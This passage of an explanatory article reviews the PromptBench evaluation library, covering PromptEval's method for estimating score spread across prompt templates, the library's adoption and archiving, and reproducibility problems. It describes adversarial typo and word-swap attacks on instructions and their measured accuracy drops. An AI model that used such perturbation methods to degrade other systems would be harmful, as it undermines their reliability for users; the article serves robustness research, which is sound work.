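Within two weeks of the first release, the team added instructions for extending the library and support for several model families, including Gemini and Mistral. It added more reasoning and reading datasets in January 2024, vision-language models on 13 March, GPT-4o on 26 May, and DyVal 2 and PromptEval on 19 August. This release history comes from a copy of the project's README on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. According to the README, the packaged version can lag behind the code on GitHub, so researchers should report the exact version they used.

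The vision-language tests follow the same four steps, but the model receives images as well as text. In PromptBench's *Multi-Modal Models*, the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 900 questions from MMMU, a test that uses diagrams, tables and other images from many academic subjects. It scores 33.3% with a template that begins "You are a helpful assistant" and 31.6% with a plainer one, a difference of 16 questions.

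Which of those two scores should a researcher report? PromptEval offers a way to avoid the choice.

### PromptEval: estimating the spread of scores

*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes reporting how a model's score varies across many prompt templates. The median describes typical performance. The 95th percentile approximates what a skilled prompt writer could get, and the 5th approximates what an inexperienced user might get. This approach is closer to everyday use than PromptRobust's search for the most harmful wording.

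The obstacle is the number of evaluations. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running all of them under 100 templates takes about 1.4 million. PromptEval runs a small sample of these and predicts the results of the rest.

It first assumes that the chance of a right answer depends on the quality of the template, θ, and the difficulty of the question, β:

P(right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(θ − β)))

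When θ and β are equal, the chance is 50%. A template with θ = 1 has a 73% chance on a question with β = 0 and a 12% chance on one with β = 3. The simplest form of this model is the Rasch model from educational testing, with templates in place of students.

The program balances its sampling so that no template or question is evaluated much more often than another. At each step, it picks at random from the templates with the fewest evaluations so far. It then picks a question not yet tried with that template, again from those with the fewest evaluations, and repeats until the budget runs out.

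Next, the program finds the values of θ and β that best fit the observed answers. With few observations per template, it helps to estimate θ from features of the template's text, such as its punctuation or a numerical summary of its meaning. The program then gives each template an estimated score:

(right answers observed + sum of predicted chances on the untested questions) ÷ number of questions

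The 100 estimated scores, put in order, give the median and the other percentiles.

With a budget of 200 evaluations for one MMLU subject, each of 100 templates would get two questions, so its raw score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. These scores would vary widely even if all the templates were equally good. PromptEval avoids this by using every answer to a question, under any template, to help estimate the question's difficulty.

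Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on MMLU and two other benchmarks for which they had complete results. Every version of PromptEval estimated the spread much better than raw averages did. Their headline result is that it can accurately estimate the percentiles over 100 MMLU templates with as many evaluations as two ordinary single-template runs, about 28,000 out of 1.4 million, or 2%. PromptBench's README gives a slightly more cautious figure, an error of around 2% from 5% of the data.

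The median is the easiest figure to estimate, and 200 evaluations per task were usually enough. The extremes take more evaluations to estimate, which matters to anyone who mainly wants to know how badly an ordinary user might fare. The advantage over raw averages also shrinks when there are only 20 templates.

A theorem guarantees that the estimates approach the true values as the numbers of templates and questions grow, if the formula is correct. The formula implies that a better template improves the odds of a correct answer on every question, but real templates probably help on some questions and hurt on others, as the paraphrase experiments of Faghih and colleagues suggest. This matters less for a template's average score. The tests against complete results are better evidence that the method works in practice than the theorem is.

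Users also have to choose the templates. A pool of near-identical ones will give a narrow spread, even if the estimate is accurate. The MMLU templates differed in separators, spacing and similar formatting, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of typos or changes of wording.

### How 15 models responded to 100 templates

To check their method on MMLU, Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, under all 100 templates. Each model's average score across the 57 subjects changed relatively little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, however, the gap between a model's best and worst templates averaged around 10 percentage points for most models. Two templates chosen at random would usually differ by less, because that gap compares the two extremes of 100 templates.

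No template was best for every model. The researchers ranked the templates by each model's scores in each subject and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Across the 15 models, W was never much above 0.25 in any subject. Each model's own rankings were not very consistent from subject to subject, and the most consistent model, Gemma-7B-it, reached 0.45. Templates that differed in one feature were not reliably closer in score than templates that differed in several.

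A template that works well on one model may therefore not suit another, and a leaderboard that uses one template for all models will favour some of them by accident. The effect is small on MMLU as a whole, but it could easily change the ranking of closely matched models in a single subject.

The team also varied the instructions given to a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, which scored the answers of four models of similar ability. The ranking of the four models changed with 36 of the 100 judge templates. PromptEval estimated the spread of the judge's scores from about 2% of the evaluations, so researchers can also use it to check the judge models they use to avoid rigid scoring.

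## Adoption, archiving and the authors' view of repeatable evaluation, 2024 to 2026

PromptEval and DyVal 2, both added on 19 August 2024, are the last features in PromptBench's release history. The repository continued to gain GitHub stars, from 2,606 in May 2025, as counted by Ecosyste.ms, to about 2,800 a year later. But many people star a repository only to bookmark it and never run the code.

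### Who used the code

The clearest case of reuse is OpenCompass's prompt-attack feature, which runs on PromptBench's code and offers six of the library's seven attack methods, omitting translation.

The manual's example attacks an instruction for WNLI, a small test of whether one sentence follows from another. "Assess the connection" becomes "Assess the attach", "classify" becomes "sorted", and accuracy falls from 59.15% to 40.85%. Those percentages fit WNLI's 71 validation questions, so the model answered 13 fewer correctly after the attack. Always choosing the more common label would score 56.3%, so the model could barely do the task even before the attack. The feature shows that another team found the attack code worth building on, but it doesn't show how many people have used it.

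The team also merged in outside code from PromptEval, whose developers kept their own repository. By June 2026, OpenTrain, a directory of research code, recommended PromptEval's repository for new work and listed PromptBench as a historical version. PromptEval's repository had not changed since December 2024 either.

Some researchers used the library in their experiments. In *Mixup Model Merge*, Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) used it to test a way of merging two fine-tuned models by mixing their parameters in a random ratio. They attacked merged Llama 2 models with DeepWordBug, BertAttack and StressTest on SST-2 and CoLA, a grammar test. Under StressTest, a model merged from a mathematics model and a coding model lost 98.53% of its CoLA score with ordinary merging and 6.42% with the new method.

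That looks like a huge gain in robustness, but some other results suggest caution. One ordinary merged model scored 10.55% on SST-2 before any attack, far below chance. The new method raised this score to 73.17% and cut the PDR from 38.04% to 7.68%. As with the lowest scores in PromptRobust, unreadable answers probably caused the low score, so the new method may mainly have fixed the answer format. In the one SST-2 comparison where both versions started above 90%, the new method worsened the PDR from 29.05% to 34.55%.

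In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) tested ways to protect a model from damaged instructions. They used PromptBench's PDR metric and six of its instructions for each of three datasets, but wrote their own attack code based on TextAttack, the package on which PromptBench's attacks also depend. The best approach was to have the model repair the instruction before following it. Repeating the repair up to five times cut the average PDR by 44.3%, and training the model to make repairs increased the reduction to 59.2%. The untrained result is more reliable because some of the training examples came from PromptBench, as did the test instructions.

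*Towards Self-Robust LLMs* (2026) trains models to resist noisy prompts and tests them with four of PromptBench's attacks. It also gives an example of a bad TextFooler error, in which an instruction to judge whether a sentence's grammar is acceptable becomes one about "ses typist". The attacks have become something of a convention, though they tend to change the meaning of prompts.

Other papers mention the library only as background. *Hierarchical Prompting Taxonomy* (Budagam, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes it in a survey of earlier work, then presents its own framework of five prompting strategies. PromptBench already had versions of four of them. A citation like this is evidence that researchers know about the library, but not that its code saved them any work.

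### From "continuously supported" to read-only

Zhu and colleagues promised in the abstract of their 2024 journal paper that the code "will be continuously supported". In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms dated the latest code change to 29 April 2025. It counted 209 commits (saved sets of changes) by 17 people, and its figures imply that one person made 97 of them.

By March 2026, the PromptBench repository had 2,787 stars and 219 forks and was in Microsoft's archive, a collection of read-only projects kept "for historical interest or community forking". Wang's GitHub profile also labels it a public archive, but still features it among six chosen projects. OpenTrain dates the last change to 20 February 2026. A read-only repository cannot accept changes, so it was probably archived between that date and some time in March.

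Microsoft's listing does not give a reason for the archiving. Wang had left the company in 2024, more than a year earlier, and is now an assistant professor of data science at William & Mary, a university in Virginia, according to the university's *Jindong Wang* page. There is no evidence that Wang's departure and the archiving are connected.

Anyone can still download the code, and its licence lets them continue the project. The 221 forks that GitHub showed in June 2026 are copies of the code, not evidence that anyone is continuing it. The official version will not get support for new models unless Microsoft reopens it. The last language model in its release history is GPT-4o, from May 2024.

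Promptfoo, one of the tools in the 2024 comparison table, had about 8,700 commits by August 2026 and now belongs to OpenAI, though it remains open source. It is mainly for developers who want to test and attack their own applications, so it does not replace PromptBench for research. OpenAI now also controls a tool that people use to test its models.

Two general alternatives for research are Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and LM Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI. Inspect divides a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer, much as PromptBench divides it into replaceable parts. LM Evaluation Harness gives each task a version number and prints it beside the score, which PromptBench does not do.

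### What the design implies about repeatable evaluation

The journal paper has no separate argument about reproducibility, so the authors' view has to be inferred mostly from what they built. Zhu and colleagues call PromptBench an "open, general, and flexible codebase" and hope it will help researchers create new benchmarks and evaluation protocols. They evidently wanted researchers to build different tests from the same parts rather than all run one standard test.

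The shared parts remove some accidental differences between studies. If two studies load SST-2 with the same function and score it with the same metric, neither loading nor scoring can explain a gap between their results. Stored adversarial prompts also help. Finding one is slow, but rerunning it takes a single pass through the dataset, and researchers can test every model on the same wording.

Adversarial prompts transfer poorly between models, so a new model tested only on old ones will tend to look more robust than it is. Searching for new prompts for each model gives a harsher test, but then each model is tested on different prompts.

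The team also published its results in three leaderboards, listed on PromptBench's documentation site, for adversarial prompts, dynamic evaluation and prompt engineering. Readers can use them to check general claims against the underlying numbers.

The DyVal paper is more explicit about the limits. It advises anyone comparing results to use the same model versions, and warns that its findings rest on its own prompts and code. So at least some of PromptBench's authors knew in 2023 that a shared method would not be enough to make results match.

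In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Jindong Wang* page, Wang writes that he once thought he understood current AI models but found it extremely hard to know why language models generalise, or fail to. He therefore moved into "AI understanding and evaluation". He gives DyVal as an example, and says its purpose is to understand what AI can do in order to assess its risks. He does not discuss reproducibility.

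His later work goes further in that direction. He co-wrote *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which *Nature* accepted in December 2025, according to Wang's homepage. According to the paper, ordinary benchmark scores poorly predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. Its method rates how much each question demands of several general capabilities and estimates each model's level on the same scales. An "assessor" program then uses the question ratings to predict success on new questions, including ones from unfamiliar benchmarks.

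This addresses a weakness in PromptBench, where the standard output is a total or a ratio of two totals. A user can get the same 90% score on every run and still not know which tenth of the questions the model will get wrong. Because the paper is a collaboration, though, it is better evidence of Wang's later interests than of the PromptBench team's views in 2023.

### What shared code cannot fix

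PromptBench can repeat a test on a closed model only while the company still offers that model. The README lists PaLM 2 as a supported model, but Google has since withdrawn it, so nobody can repeat an old PaLM 2 test with any library. Researchers can avoid this problem by using open models and keeping the exact files.

Differences can also come from the version of the library itself. Ecosyste.ms found no tagged releases in the repository, so "we used PromptBench" could refer to any of 209 versions of the code, or to an older packaged copy. The README's installation example uses Python 3.9, which stopped getting security fixes in October 2025, and its instructions for installing TextAttack don't specify a version.

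OpenCompass's instructions fix TextAttack at version 0.3.8 but download whatever version of PromptBench is current. Because PromptBench has been archived, that version no longer changes, so users now get the same one each time.

Chance also affects benchmark scores. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, ran four open models 50 times on each question in four benchmarks, with the usual randomness left on. On GSM8K, the school mathematics test, Llama 3.1 8B's best run scored 18.6 points higher than its worst. The gap for the other three models was between 2.3 and 4.8 points.

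Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 18.6-point spread. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, and Llama averaged 85.6%. By the formula in the same paper, the standard deviation between runs should be at most about one point, so 50 runs should span four or five points. One or more faulty runs would be a more likely explanation. Still, even a three-point gap is enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

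PromptBench's tutorial largely avoids this variation by using a near-zero temperature. This makes the results easier to repeat, but they may not match what users get. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% with the randomness turned off and averaged 29.0% across the 50 random runs. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it scored higher with the randomness turned off (74.5%, compared with an average of 71.1%).

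Users also supply their own prompts and their own method for reading answers. The zeros in PromptRobust and DyVal suggest that this method can matter more than anything the library standardises.

### Which models were the most robust?

The authors' papers are inconsistent on one of their main findings. The library paper reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were the most robust to adversarial prompts, but in PromptRobust's table, UL2 ties with GPT-4, and UL2 and T5-large are more robust than ChatGPT, which ranks fourth of six. GPT-4's rank is also doubtful because the team tested it only on prompts built to attack ChatGPT.

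The table is more trustworthy than the summary, at least for ChatGPT, and an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues gives it some independent support. Flan-T5-large lost 5.9% of its score on average and Llama 3 8B lost 19.2%, though Llama 3 8B is newer and much larger.

That does not make Flan-T5 better at understanding garbled instructions in general. Google trained the Flan models on a large collection of public language tasks, including the kinds of classification that Agrawal and colleagues used. Flan-T5 may therefore recognise the task from the sample alone and hardly need the instruction. Its ranking as most robust may partly reflect familiarity with these datasets, which would be a form of contamination that an attack on the instruction cannot detect.

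The conflict also shows the value of publishing full results. The team summarised its findings wrongly despite using shared code and a shared metric, but anyone can notice the error by checking the published table.

### Flexible parts or one fixed protocol?

A fixed protocol would give everyone the same prompt, data, attack and scoring rule, but somebody would have to choose them, and in PromptEval's experiments no template suited every model. A bad rule for reading answers would affect every published score. Developers could also tune their models to the protocol, which is the problem DyVal was meant to reduce. With a library of replaceable parts, a researcher who doubts a result can change the template or the scoring rule and check whether it still holds.

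The case against flexibility is that researchers change things and keep the old names. Three studies have reported a PDR for DeepWordBug's typos:

| Study | Models | How it chose the typos | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptRobust | Six, from T5-large to GPT-4 | A search for harmful edits, up to 30 characters | 13 |
| Agrawal and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, Flan-T5-large | Their own search, with common function words protected | 3 |
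| Zhou and colleagues | Merged Llama 2 models | Three words in random positions | 2 |

All three call the metric PDR and define it the same way, but their numbers are not comparable. Zhou and colleagues picked words at random to save computing time, which is reasonable for comparing their own models but should make the attack weaker.

In the IBM paper *perturber* (October 2026), Tran also complains that researchers across the field write their own text alterations for each new robustness study, so "typos" may refer to different edits in different studies. Tran cites PromptRobust but not the PromptBench library, which had offered shared attack code for almost three years. This suggests that the library did not become the common standard.

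Tran's solution, Perturber, standardises much less. It takes a text, the name of one of 68 alterations and a seed (a number that fixes the random choices), and returns the altered text. It does not run models or calculate scores. In Tran's tests, all 63 alterations that do not rely on a language model gave identical output over 20 repeats with each of five seeds. Any evaluation tool can then use the altered texts and test every model on the same edits.

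This is a better basis for comparing models than an attack that searches for a different weakness in each one. It cannot measure how badly a model might fail in the worst case, so PromptBench's approach is still useful.

It also shows how a standard can preserve mistakes. In a test based on six texts, a judge model rated only 74% of perturber's word-level edits as keeping the original meaning. The judge is not fully reliable. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France" as the same question. Alterations that use a language model, such as paraphrasing, may differ between runs.

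Flexibility seems worth keeping, as long as researchers record what they ran. For a PromptBench test, that means the commit, the model version, the random seed, the final prompts and the scoring code. The raw replies matter most, because anyone can score them again years later, even if the model is no longer available. With them, a researcher could check in minutes whether the four models that scored zero on DyVal reasoned badly or merely left out the angle brackets.
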